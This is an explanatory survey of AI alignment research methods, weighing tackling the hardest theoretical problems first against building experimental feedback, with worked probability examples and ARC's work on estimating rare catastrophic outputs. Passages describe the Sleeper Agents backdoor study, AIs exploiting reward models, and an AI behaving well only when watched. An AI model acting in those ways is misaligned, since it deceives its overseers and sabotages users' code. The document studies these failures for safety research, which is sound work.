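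One reviewer found much of the post insightful but thought Wentworth reasoned too much backward from the goal. The reviewer believed that people with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great alignment work without directly trying to solve the problem, and that the field could aim at deep scientific understanding instead. TsviBT half agrees, and thinks the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by collective streetlighting, but that this would take a really long time. If so, much of the case for confronting the hard part depends on how soon people will need the answer.

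Wentworth proposes recruiting people who think they see a way to make progress on problems where Carol sees none. He has found that physicists often do, and he thinks the work takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He says the field brings in people without that skill because it relies on student clubs of the effective altruism movement, and he would like the new recruits to form a mostly separate community. The reviewer who raised tractability replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. The recruits could also be mistaken about which approaches are promising, so they would still need some way to tell whether they were making progress.

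### A procedure for problems nobody knows how to solve

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* is the closest thing the hard-part-first view has to a working method. TsviBT wrote it after about a decade of trying to solve alignment and mentoring others, with unknown success, and warns that the advice is not consensus and comes without caveats or evidence.

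A beginner should start by deferring less to other people. This means finding out which beliefs they took from others and starting to doubt them, especially the background assumptions that determine what to investigate, which people can go years without questioning. But TsviBT has little patience with newcomers who immediately ask "alignment to what?", because they are often questioning the easiest assumption and avoiding what someone in the field is trying to tell them. TsviBT recommends reading Yudkowsky's less mathematical work on alignment and not much else, and thinks the field never managed to state its problems well, so nobody can look them up.

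Then the researcher plays a game called Builder/Breaker, proposing a design for a useful and safe AI and looking for the reason it cannot work. TsviBT suggests breaking about five complete designs, doing other things for a while, then coming up with one or two new designs and breaking those, along with some from the literature. TsviBT also suggests that people do this perhaps five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. The game resembles Christiano's search for a case that breaks a proposal, except that Christiano applies his search to a problem he has already defined.

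The researcher should draw a broad lesson from each failure. In the SmartVault example, the builder adds another camera, and the breaker has the thief tamper with that one too. After a few rounds, someone might propose that no design can work if it relies entirely on evidence the AI can falsify. The players then look for a counterexample, a design that relies entirely on such evidence and still works.

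TsviBT gives the example of someone who studies a chess-playing AI and decides it is too simple to be very relevant. This person should consider whether anything unlike a mind will have the same defect. TsviBT admits that such a sweeping claim is much more likely to be wrong than a narrow one, but it gives the researcher a hypothesis to attack now, so they don't have to wait years for the same conclusion to form gradually.

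The last piece of advice is to accept that other people may be unable to judge the work, and that the researcher will lose support as a result. TsviBT doesn't want anyone to sacrifice more than necessary and recommends keeping a way out. People who don't want to make these sacrifices should say so, which is healthier than taking a loosely related job and pretending that it addresses the hard part.

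One reader noted that talent for this research is as hard to judge as the research itself. Many people think they are good at big ideas, and most of them are less useful than they believe. A gifted outsider might have to spend years on more conventional AI research before anyone took them seriously. TsviBT agreed that this was a big problem and did not know what to do about it. Paying newcomers for one to four years of original investigation would properly test their ability, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option, which TsviBT has suggested to around ten people, is to take another job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. This may have worked for a few people who ended up at MIRI, including TsviBT.

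TsviBT hopes that not too many people will waste their time, because those who are getting nowhere can usually tell and give up fairly quickly. But the work may also take perseverance, so a researcher who has made no visible progress in a year has to decide whether the approach is bad or the problem is just hard, and the procedure includes no method for deciding.

### Backing off

TsviBT doesn't urge readers to follow this advice, because TsviBT ranks stopping AI's advance and making people smarter above alignment research. TsviBT even suggests that very good work on making AI's dangers clear to other people is worth significantly more at the margin than alignment research, since it helps slow AI down and is more likely to work soon. Outsiders can judge this work, unlike the kind of alignment research TsviBT advocates.

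Yudkowsky also wants humanity to back off and augment its intelligence first. When Kosoy asked how the augmented people would solve the problem, Yudkowsky answered that they could do it however they liked, once they no longer expected things to work that sometimes don't. He had his own guesses, but he thought any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment themselves further.

One reader considered this harmful to agent foundations. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived the basics of quantum mechanics, but they did useful work once they had the foundations. Another reader thought it resembled OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research. By Wentworth's standards, augmentation looks like a detour, because it leaves the hard part to someone smarter. Its defenders reply that enhanced humans would at least start with human values, whereas no one knows how to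 give those to a powerful AI.

These warnings are about what humanity as a whole should do. Someone who has decided to do alignment research anyway has to choose where to begin, and a simple calculation about time can show that it's better to start with the hard part, even when the attempt will probably fail.

### Which part to do first

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains the reasoning for starting with the hard part of a project. He used to do the easy parts first. Often he would then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, including the parts he had finished. For instance, he might spend a while making sure that an algorithm had the right statistical properties, then realize that it was not flexible enough for realistic use.

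Steinhardt advises starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time, which favors tasks that are quick or likely to fail. Going from hardest to easiest doesn't quite do this, because a task can seem hard because it is slow rather than because it is likely to fail.

Suppose that a project has two parts and needs both. Part 1 takes time *t*₁ and succeeds with probability *p*₁, and part 2 takes *t*₂ and succeeds with probability *p*₂. The researcher gives up as soon as one part fails, so the second part in the order costs time only if the first succeeds:

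- Part 1 first: *t*₁ + *p*₁*t*₂
- Part 2 first: *t*₂ + *p*₂*t*₁

Part 1 should go first when the time it takes divided by its chance of failure, *t*₁/(1 − *p*₁), is smaller than the same ratio for part 2, *t*₂/(1 − *p*₂).

Suppose the hard part takes 10 months and has a 10% chance of success, while the easy part takes 3 months and has a 90% chance. Dividing each part's time by its chance of failure gives about 11 for the hard part and 30 for the easy part, so the hard part, with the lower ratio, should go first. That order takes 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 10.3 months on average, while the reverse takes 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has real ones for alignment.

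The rule doesn't always put the hard part first. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. Doing the easy task first saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for doing the hard one first. This assumes that failure shows up only at the end of a task. If it can show up at any moment, it's slightly better to do the hard task first, because a failure will probably show up well before the four hours are up.

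*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a short LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to alignment. It considers an agenda that needs solutions to A, B and C, where C looks very hard. All the effort that goes into A is wasted if nobody can solve C. The author finds working on A especially worrying when it gives quick feedback, because the researcher then constantly feels that they are making progress. Working on A still makes sense if it helps with C or shows whether C is tractable.

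A commenter replied that easy problems often help, because they build the tools and intuition for harder ones. In the example with months, if finishing the easy part cut the hard part from 10 months to 8, starting with the easy part would take 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2 months, slightly less than starting with the hard part.

Another commenter doubted that a project usually needs to solve its hardest part, and described a childcare booking company. The company wants its calendar to always be up to date and available, even when a customer loses their internet connection. A well-known result in computer science rules out a complete guarantee of both. The company would be foolish to start with this problem, because an occasional outdated calendar does little harm and it can get on with marketing and background checks.

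*Focus on the Hardest Part First* answers that a company can earn a bit more by solving a problem a bit better, but an AI built with 90% of the necessary understanding would still kill everyone. The commenter was not convinced, and suggested that the real disagreement was about whether a single self-improving AI would take control of the future. If no AI can do that, partial solutions may be quite valuable, and the case for choosing problems by tractability becomes much stronger.

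These calculations also assume that researchers notice when a part has failed. In the example with months, suppose they always notice when the easy part fails, but notice when the hard part fails only with probability *d*. If they start with the hard part, they go on to the easy part whenever the hard part succeeds or they miss its failure. The average time becomes 10 + 3 × (1 − 0.9*d*), or 13 − 2.7*d* months. Starting with the easy part still takes 12 months on average, so starting with the hard part is faster only if *d* is greater than about 0.37.

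Researchers who miss a failure may finish both parts and wrongly believe they have a solution, which is a bigger problem than the lost months. The order in which they work on the parts doesn't affect how often this happens.

| Chance of noticing that the hard part failed | Average months, hard part first | Chance of a real solution | Chance of a false solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 9% | 81% |
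| 37% | 12.0 | 9% | 51% |
| 90% | 10.6 | 9% | 8% |
| 100% | 10.3 | 9% | 0% |

Even researchers who catch nine out of ten failures would reach a false solution almost as often as a real one. In alignment, a false solution could be worse than none, because a company might rely on it. The advice to go straight at the hard part therefore depends on researchers getting some feedback there.

Before completing any part of a project, Steinhardt looks for a quick way to find out whether each part is feasible. In theoretical work this often means looking for a counterexample, either to the main result or to a step on the way to it. When something fails, he asks why, since a single failed attempt may have covered only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea. He doesn't rule out an approach just because it seems unlikely to work, and he often becomes more optimistic about an idea he doubted after trying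 and failing to refute it. Anyone who follows TsviBT's advice to generalize far from each failure could use the same methods. They are harder to apply to a question such as what values are, because researchers first have to agree on what would count as a counterexample.

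## The case for finding feedback first

Theorists who cannot say what would count as a counterexample may be wrong for years without finding out. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argued that this will probably happen to anyone who tries to solve alignment in advance, mainly by reasoning. He agreed that nobody could safely experiment on an AGI for the decades that alignment might take, which is the worry that leads people to try. But he thought that hardly any field had made much progress without a steady supply of new evidence, so alignment researchers should look for clever ways to get it.

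Part of his argument is that logic alone doesn't show a theorist which lines of reasoning lead to something useful. Each stage of an argument has many possible next steps, and even if all of them are valid, the number of possible arguments grows exponentially. With three valid choices at each step, there are about 3.5 billion twenty-step arguments. Evidence narrows the search by giving the theorist something specific to explain, such as a trained agent that runs past a coin to the end of the level.

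Theorists also make mistakes, and Millidge thinks that without evidence to correct them, they almost inevitably go astray and can only recover by returning to their premises. If an argument has twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all twenty are sound is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

Now suppose the theorist runs a check after every five steps, and the check repairs 80% of the blocks that contain a mistake. A block is sound before the check with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. Repairing 80% of the remaining 0.226 raises that probability to about 0.955. All four blocks are then sound with probability 0.955⁴, or about 0.83. Without checks, the theorist would have to get each step right more than 99% of the time to do as well.

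This assumes that the check measures the right thing. If an experiment misses half the mistakes it should catch, the theorist would repair only 40% of the faulty blocks. A misleading experiment can also lead a theorist to abandon correct steps.

| Check after every five steps | Chance that the whole argument is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Repairs 80% of faulty blocks | 0.83 |
| Repairs 40% of faulty blocks | 0.56 |
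| Repairs 80% of faulty blocks, spoils 10% of sound ones | 0.59 |
| Repairs 80% of faulty blocks, spoils 23% of sound ones | 0.36 |

The arithmetic is slightly too pessimistic about theory, because it assumes that a conclusion rests on a single argument that one bad step ruins. If two independent twenty-step arguments support the conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound rises to 0.59. But people who share premises seldom produce independent arguments. Mathematicians do follow very long arguments without experiments, but they can check each step with proof.

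Scarce evidence also affects how researchers organize themselves. When a field has little data, many theories fit the data about equally well, and researchers can't easily tell which is right. Millidge says the field then usually splits into schools, each with a charismatic founder who makes most of the arguments and followers who fill in the details. Rival schools build ever more elaborate cases against each other without settling anything. His examples are astronomy before the telescope, most of medicine before the twentieth century, and much of macroeconomics today. He tentatively adds high-energy physics, where new experimental results are extremely hard to get, as a sign that very clever people are not immune. He notes that such a period probably feels exciting to the people working in it.

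Macroeconomists have enormous amounts of data, but they mostly can't run the same economy twice with different interest rates. Alignment researchers are in a similar position, since they have plenty of data about language models but disagree about whether it bears on superintelligence.

Still, building things can reveal problems that theorists weren't discussing. Theorists had worried about AIs that exploit human ratings, as in the SmartVault. In practice, engineers could not collect enough ratings to train on directly, so they trained a second network to predict the ratings and rewarded the AI according to those predictions. The AI can therefore exploit the second network's mistakes too. A LessWrong writer who pointed this out was somewhat comforted that people can study the problem now, before models are powerful enough to kill anyone, but added that this can't last forever.

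### Steam engines, evolution and relativity

Millidge's main historical example is the steam engine. Thomas Savery built one in the 1690s and Thomas Newcomen a better one in 1712, and in the 1760s James Watt made the engine far more efficient by condensing the steam in a separate chamber. Physicists only began to explain the limits of such engines in the early nineteenth century and did not have the full theory until the 1870s. Practice was ahead of theory by at least 50 years, or by more than 150 if we count from the first engines to the full theory. Millidge thinks machine learning looks a lot like this, with tinkerers adding parts to their designs while a simple theory remains undiscovered.

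The historian Eugene Ferguson agrees that nobody clearly understood the thermodynamics of Newcomen's steam engine until around 1860, but he calls earlier work on atmospheric pressure an "indispensable prerequisite" of the engine. The engine filled a cylinder with steam and then cooled it, so that the steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, and the pressure of the air outside drove the piston. Ferguson argues that Galileo, Torricelli and Pascal first had to establish that the atmosphere exerts pressure, and that von Guericke, Huygens and Papin had to find ways to make that pressure do work.

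Anton Howes, in *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier*, also traces the engine to atmospheric pressure rather than the expansive force of steam, though he leaves open whether Newcomen needed the discoveries about it. Historians also dispute how an ironmonger far from London's scientists could have learned of them. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but he probably relied on some knowledge of air pressure that other people had gained by experiment. The case is a better example of alternating between theory and experiment, as Millidge recommends, than of tinkering alone.

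Evolution is an odder example. Millidge points out that people could have derived it from a few simple facts: children take after their parents, some individuals raise more offspring than others, and the difference depends partly on inherited traits. Evidence for these facts had been available for practically all of human history, yet the theory came only with Darwin and Wallace. Millidge takes this to show how bad people are at reasoning their way to new conclusions, even when the reasoning is easy. But if the evidence was there all along, more of it might not have helped much, and people may have lacked the right question instead.

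General relativity is almost the only exception Millidge allows. He excludes special relativity because physicists already had puzzling results about the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and because Poincaré and Lorentz reached the theory at nearly the same time as Einstein. Even with general relativity, Einstein could check his equations against a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Alignment theorists have no comparable measurement of a superintelligence.

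None of these people had to succeed on the first try. According to the American Physical Society's *July 2, 1698* (2018), Savery's engines were prone to exploding because they were poorly sealed, and Savery let Newcomen copy one to experiment on in his backyard. If it had exploded there, other engineers could still have learned from it. When Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years, he was also assuming unlimited retries.

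The historical record is therefore a problem for both camps. If theory without evidence almost never works, researchers who start with the hard part are counting on alignment to be an exception. Feedback-first researchers, in turn, need weak systems to fail in the same ways as strong ones if practice works through failures that people survive.

The closest thing to a critical try in Millidge's survey is the atomic bomb, which physicists built with most of the theory already in place. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the complete design. Its designers trusted it because they understood the physics well enough to know which smaller experiments would show whether the bomb would work. Alignment researchers would need a similar understanding before they could rely on small experiments instead of a full test.

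Millidge admits that lessons from weak models may not carry over to stronger ones. In that case he would try to contain an AGI long enough to find out why, and he is more optimistic than most that this could work. If containment failed, he would share Yudkowsky's pessimism. Researchers would then have to build a general theory of intelligence and values using whatever they had learned from machine learning, neuroscience and psychology, and they would have one attempt at applying it.

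### Making feedback where there is none

Millidge mainly proposes that researchers deliberately create the failures they fear, such as hidden optimizers or deception, in today's models and learn to measure them. These models are still too weak to be dangerous. With enough cases, researchers might find a theory general enough to apply to AGI. He thinks people who study the insides of networks are especially lucky because they can inspect any part of a network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. He also wants researchers to measure how well current alignment methods hold up as models grow.

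Evan Hubinger and colleagues created deception of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Researchers can test methods for detecting deception on models like these, which are known to have the flaw, although a planted flaw may differ from one that arises by itself.

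Some questions have no obvious experiment. A commenter arguing with TsviBT suspected that this is often because nobody has seriously tried to design one. In the commenter's view, every topic is in the dark until someone makes a specific effort to "build a streetlight".

The two then tried to build one. TsviBT thinks a mind sometimes gains an idea that reorganizes the rest of its thinking, much as programmers may rewrite a whole program in a new style rather than add a function to it. As far as TsviBT knows, people who study how networks represent concepts aren't trying to deal with this. The commenter proposed an experiment with code in two styles. A model would learn simple tasks, such as spotting syntax errors, in both styles, then learn to write documentation for code in only one. The prediction was that it would not be able to document code in the other.

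The commenter expected this to be the wrong test, and TsviBT agreed, because it seemed to test whether a skill carries over. TsviBT suggested studying a system that plays gambling games but doesn't explicitly understand probability, to see whether someone who can look at only part of its internals notices that it will develop that understanding. The commenter was keen to see this research, though it looked too big for a pilot project. Within a few messages, a poor experiment had led to a more relevant one, on a question that had seemed impossible to study by experiment.

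TsviBT still favors theory, because there may be no path to the important problems that is feasible, familiar and easy to check. In TsviBT's view, language models are not minds, so studying them teaches people little about minds, and the best evidence comes from introspection. The commenter answered that introspection is unreliable. TsviBT granted that it isn't easy but insisted that it is feedback. Introspection is weak feedback for correcting mistakes, though, because the same mind produces both the theory and the evidence for it.

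The Wright brothers built their own source of feedback. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* describes how, in 1901, they began to doubt the aerodynamic data behind their designs. They built a wind tunnel, with a balance for comparing models, and tested more than two hundred wings and wing sections. By early 1902 they had the best aerodynamic data in the world. They had good reason to trust the tunnel because its results matched how their gliders had flown. Alignment researchers can also build experiments that stand in for the real thing, but they have no superintelligent system to check the results against.

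### The hodge-podge loop

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training program, argued for alternating theory with experiment in a comment on Wentworth's 2024 post. He objected to the story of Alice, who gives up on ELK, because he thought the theoretical objections to ELK and debate were far too weak to justify abandoning either. He compared this to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast method solves every case, but this doesn't rule out fast methods for restricted versions of the problem.

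In Kidd's loop, researchers propose a solution, often on theoretical grounds, and look for ways to break it on paper. They turn the objections into experiments on leading language models, then use the results to improve the proposal or think of another. He hopes this will produce a "hodge-podge" of imperfect methods good enough to align an early AI that can help with the remaining research. He doesn't want to rely entirely on that plan, and also supports experiments designed to show how it could fail.

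As an example of progress, Kidd cites an experiment on debate by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), who found that more persuasive AI debaters led judges to more truthful answers. If they had treated the theoretical objections to debate as final, they would not have run the experiment.

In *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (2022), Cleo Nardo had already proposed studying combinations of methods on a scale that could occupy more than 6,000 full-time researchers and developers. Wentworth replied that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases for roughly the same reasons. Five methods that each miss 20% of dangerous behavior would together miss 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if their failures were independent, but still 20% if they all failed in the same cases.

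Researchers have good reason to plant failures deliberately, because they can then measure this overlap. But they can't measure it for hidden problems, which Wentworth argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* are what make iterative design fail.

### Training people to invent feedback

Raemon, who works on the LessWrong forum, proposed in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) that researchers could learn to create better feedback loops and use them to get better at thinking. Alignment particularly motivated him, as a field where the most respected researchers often disagree even about what good thinking looks like. He had been trying to think better for twelve years and believed he had improved, though the improvement was not overwhelmingly obvious.

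He began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that people can solve without much formal physics or mathematics. He would work on a puzzle until he was 95% confident in his answer, look up the solution and then ask how he could have solved it better. He graded himself mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think. Over a longer period he checked whether he was getting better at the puzzles, and over an even longer one, at his job. He had tested the method for only a couple of weeks and said it was too early to tell whether it worked.

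One reader suggested judging a feedback loop by its speed, its noise and how much information each result carries. An archer sees where the arrow lands within a second or two. A forecaster may wait months for a single yes-or-no result, but can learn more from it by writing down the reasoning behind the forecast beforehand.

Raemon also sketched an expensive experiment. A large group of people would spend a few months on hard problems from several different fields, in random order, and predict along the way whether their current approach was a dead end. If the training worked, people who worked on a given problem late in the program would do better on it than people who worked on it early. This could show whether people can learn judgment that carries over to unfamiliar fields, which alignment theorists need.

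Another reader replied that a feedback loop requires a goal, a way to check how far you are from it, and a way to get closer. Engineers usually have all three. In early science, people don't yet know what they are aiming at, and most of the work is finding the right question. When Darwin boarded the *Beagle*, he assumed, like nearly every other naturalist, that species were permanent. The reader could not see what feedback would have led Darwin to an idea he wasn't considering.

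On this view, feedback that comes too early can do harm. Alignment researchers who must always have something to measure may replace a confusion they should have kept thinking about, perhaps for years, with the nearest formally defined concept. The reader noted that books that founded fields, such as Darwin's and Carnot's, contain little or no mathematics.

Raemon answered that he was writing about how to train researchers, and that nobody should choose research problems by how good their feedback is. Like Wentworth, he thought many people were already streetlighting, or choosing problems because they were easy to work on, but he saw the alternative as exploring a direction for months or years and hoping to have good taste. He said he would be extremely surprised if his critics spent a day thinking about feedback loops for early science and came up with nothing worth trying.

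One of those critics said the focus on feedback was closer to what had gone wrong with alignment research than to what it had been missing. But the same critic offered the physicist Michael Faraday as a counterexample, since he had excellent feedback loops and was exceptionally good at finding the next question. Darwin may be a weaker counterexample to Raemon than he seems, because he used to predict what rock formations would look like before he reached them. The reader who cited Darwin acknowledged that this habit may have helped him notice small differences that others missed.

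Feedback of this kind tests the researcher's judgment rather than the theory. *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, a later series of posts by Raemon, includes learning to predict how one's own plans will turn out and checking how often the predictions come true. A researcher studying what values are could do this without first defining them, for example by predicting whether an approach will still look promising in three months. After a few years, a researcher who is making no progress would at least know how far to trust their expectation that the next year will go better.

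## How theory can be checked without a dangerous AI to test

Researchers can test a theory itself as well as their own judgment. Some theorists, whose position is between the two camps, choose a problem because they think it is central, then look for quick ways to find out if an idea about it is wrong. They use counterexamples, exact definitions and proofs, and they test their theory's predictions on small networks.

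### Looking for a story of failure

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano explains that after he proposes a training method, he checks it by looking for a plausible story in which it produces a deceptive AI. The story starts out vague, so he adds details, such as how the AI gets control of a camera or what its operators were trying to build. If the detailed story contradicts itself or known facts about the world, he drops it. If it still makes sense, he concludes that the method can't handle the worst case and tries to design one that can.

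He went through all of these steps with imitative generalization, a proposal meant for cases like the SmartVault. Ordinary training looks for any model of the world that predicts the video well, even if no person could understand it. Imitative generalization would look for a model that people can understand, perhaps with AI help, and use to predict the video themselves. They could then use the same model to work out whether the camera shows what is really happening.

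In Christiano's failure story, the AI models the world atom by atom. The computer that stores the video is made of atoms too, so the AI can predict the next image by reading it off the simulated computer. It never has to learn which atoms make up a diamond or a thief. Facts that connect atoms to diamonds would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. People end up with a model that predicts every image, but they can't use it to find out whether the diamond is there.

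This story turned out to be impossible because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it can't simulate itself in that much detail. But Christiano found the same problem when he replaced the atoms with simpler concepts that people would still find alien. He decided that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

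When Christiano can't find a failure story for a method, he makes the method more concrete, which usually makes it easier to break. If he still can't find one once the method is precise, he thinks people should build it and see how it works. When every method he knows seems bound to fail, he checks the failure stories for contradictions, and may add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. As a last resort, he tries to combine the stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible. He would count that as a kind of success, because it would show which extra facts about the world any solution must rely on.

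Aiming at the worst case makes checking fast, because one story of how a method fails is enough to reject it. Working out how the method would behave in practice takes much longer. Christiano can also use extreme toy cases, such as the AI that simulates atoms, because a method meant to work in every case has to work in those too.

This process is fast only for rejecting methods. One reader objected that accepting a method means ruling out every plausible failure story, which seems to require understanding how the method behaves. Christiano replied that researchers can move quickly until failure stories become hard to find, and that they are a long way from that point. Even then, he doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. He hopes for convincing arguments and some years of people looking for a failure story without finding one.

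How much confidence those years should add depends on whether the critics have blind spots. Suppose a new method has a 10% chance of being sound, and critics have a 50% chance each year of finding the flaw in an unsound one. If they find nothing in five years, the chance that the method is sound rises to 78%. Now suppose that half of all unsound methods have flaws that these critics would never think of. Five years without a failure story would raise the chance to only 18%, and further years would add almost nothing. Christiano accepts that experiments may still reveal failures nobody anticipated.

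The method also depends on Christiano's judgment of what is plausible. Another reader pointed out that every proposal faces the general worry that nobody can fully control what an AI learns or how it will behave in new circumstances. Christiano wants a story that explains what the AI is thinking and why this leads to disaster, but he agreed that deciding when a story has enough detail takes discretion. The reader liked the method but doubted his own ability to use it.

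Christiano compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a theorist who thinks an algorithm will be slow on some network can write down the whole network, which isn't possible for everything that happens in a story about the world.

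### When the worst case is too strict

A worst-case standard can reject methods that would have worked. Christiano rejected plain human feedback because of a story much like the SmartVault's. He thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but it was far from certain and might take a long time. A company that applied his standard to its products would have to give up human feedback even if it was working well.

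Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, later estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That leaves a 70 to 80 percent chance that they could work in principle, though he thinks developers may still implement them too badly to prevent a takeover. These estimates are for the methods as a group. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

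Other critics think the standard is so strict that no method could meet it. Christiano's optimism comes partly from an intuition that an AI searching for ways to kill its makers is an avoidable mistake, like software that lets an attacker record every keystroke. One reader compared this failure to a bridge collapsing as soon as it is finished, which rarely happens to real bridges. Another replied that nobody can yet sketch an AI "bridge" that would stay up. Christiano also argues that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one. This is a decent reason to try, but he concedes that the alignment problem is much less precise than most of those problems.

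These objections are weaker because he doesn't want everyone to work this way. In 2021 he already thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so experimental work couldn't wait for them. He now thinks that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, and that he underrated it in 2016. He presents his own research as a backup in case the usual methods fail. A backup should work where those methods don't, so it makes sense to hold it to a stricter standard.

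### Testing a definition

Wentworth's advice to operationalize vague concepts also gives theorists a way to check them. His example in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* is his own work on abstraction. He started with some examples of abstraction and a rough idea that it means throwing away most of the information about something while keeping whatever is relevant far away. He then looked for a definition that matched all the examples and let him prove the rough idea. A proposed definition can therefore fail because it gets an example wrong, or because the rough idea, which seemed obvious, turns out to be false once it is stated exactly.

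Suppose people standing in a line pass along a message of two binary digits. Everyone copies the first digit perfectly, but each person has a 10% chance of flipping the second. After 20 people, the second digit matches the original about 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Only the first digit is useful to someone at the end of the line, so by Wentworth's account it is the right summary of the message. His Telephone Theorem generalizes this result, and he says researchers could in principle check whether the information in a real system approaches a limit as the theorem predicts.

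Shimi warned that people can become attached to a neat definition and stop noticing what it misses. In the example of the line of people, the second digit may have been the important one. Abstraction that keeps only what is relevant far away could also leave out things people care about that have few distant effects, such as a pain someone never mentions. IanWS had a similar worry about defining boundaries as Markov blankets.

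Wentworth replied that when a concept has no right definition, the concept was usually already confused. That is sometimes true, but a theorist could use this argument to dismiss any example that a favorite definition gets wrong. Another reader compared the danger to the McNamara fallacy, named after the US defense secretary who judged progress in the Vietnam War by what he could count. That reader wanted people to be free to ask why anyone expects a simple definition to exist in a given area. Theorists can reduce this risk by testing a definition on examples they didn't use to build it, much as engineers test a network on data they didn't use to train it.

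### What a proof leaves open

Computers can check even very long proofs, such as the roughly 600,000 lines that AI agents wrote for a safety startup in about a week (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 478*). But as with the theorems about shutdown, a checked proof may still rest on assumptions that don't fit real AI systems.

Many existing theoretical results are about idealized learners such as the Solomonoff inductor, which considers every program that could have produced its data and therefore needs unlimited computing power. The Alignment Project, a funding program at AISI, asks in its learning theory agenda for guarantees about agents that could run on today's largest computers. One of the agenda's questions is how to plan, and how to measure how far an agent falls short of the best possible one, in a reasonable amount of time.

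Even proofs about practical training methods can fall short of guaranteeing safety. Some results on debate assume that training has reached an equilibrium, where neither AI could do better by changing only its own strategy. If it hasn't, the guarantee may not hold. Other results show that a system will have some property, such as honesty, in all but a small fraction *ε* of cases. If *ε* is 1 in 10,000 and the system makes a million decisions, the guarantee allows about 100 failures. That may be fine for a chatbot, but one failure could be too many for a system that can copy itself out of its developer's control.

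For some problems on its agenda, AISI wants both proof and experiment. One hypothesis is that false arguments are harder to keep consistent than true ones, so giving AI debaters more logical rules to check each other against will eliminate false arguments faster. AISI wants researchers to turn this into an exact claim and test it.

Christiano has a similar view of security proofs in cryptography. He expects that someone with a background in theory could take almost any practical system that is supposedly provably secure and describe attacks that the proof doesn't cover. Such a proof is still useful, because it rules out a class of attacks and engineers can learn from it where to look for the rest.

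Kosoy has a different complaint, that formal proof is a poor model of reasoning in general. She was criticizing plans, including some of Christiano's, that would divide an AI's work into small steps so that people could check each one separately, like the lines of a proof. She argues that people mostly reason by doing real and imagined experiments, building models to explain the results, and using those models to decide what to do or think next. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may have to learn a new way of talking about the subject, and nobody can learn that from one small piece. She thinks much of MIRI's research makes the same mistake.

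Her argument counts against treating proof as a template for how AIs or their overseers should think, but it doesn't give theorists a reason to stop proving things about networks. For the same reason, she doubts Christiano's attempt to formalize heuristic arguments, which are educated guesses about a calculation, such as treating two quantities as independent unless there is reason to think they are related. That project has since become the main work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and recent results give some idea of how far it can go.

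### Predicting a network without running it

Suppose developers have a detector that recognizes catastrophic behavior, and want to train an AI to trigger it as rarely as possible. They first have to know how often the AI triggers it. They could run the AI on random inputs and count, but this can take impractically long if catastrophes are rare.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare event. Suppose the detector goes off only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by counting would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the chance of each separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million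 samples.

ARC generalized this hope into what it calls the matching sampling principle. The first version was roughly that, for any type of network, there is an estimator that can predict a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in about the same time. The estimator is given a short explanation of the network's structure.

This version had a loophole, because the explanation could state the average and the estimator could copy it. ARC's researchers fixed this by giving the network a second input, the context, and asking for good estimates on average over random contexts. The explanation would then have to help with many questions about the network. The researchers found the loophole by comparing the definition with the idea it was supposed to express, as Wentworth recommends.

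The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't formally defined. Suppose an estimator runs a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 every time, but its explanation of the network gives no reason to expect anything except 0 on the rest. Ordinary sampling would put the average output at 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator should put it at 100/2ⁿ. The mechanistic answer, though counterintuitive, makes sense if the network is an AI that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, because its good behavior on the inputs people have tried is then little evidence of how it behaves on the others.

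*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to each resulting number. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, *n* units in each layer and polynomial activation functions. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, and the inputs from a standard normal distribution.

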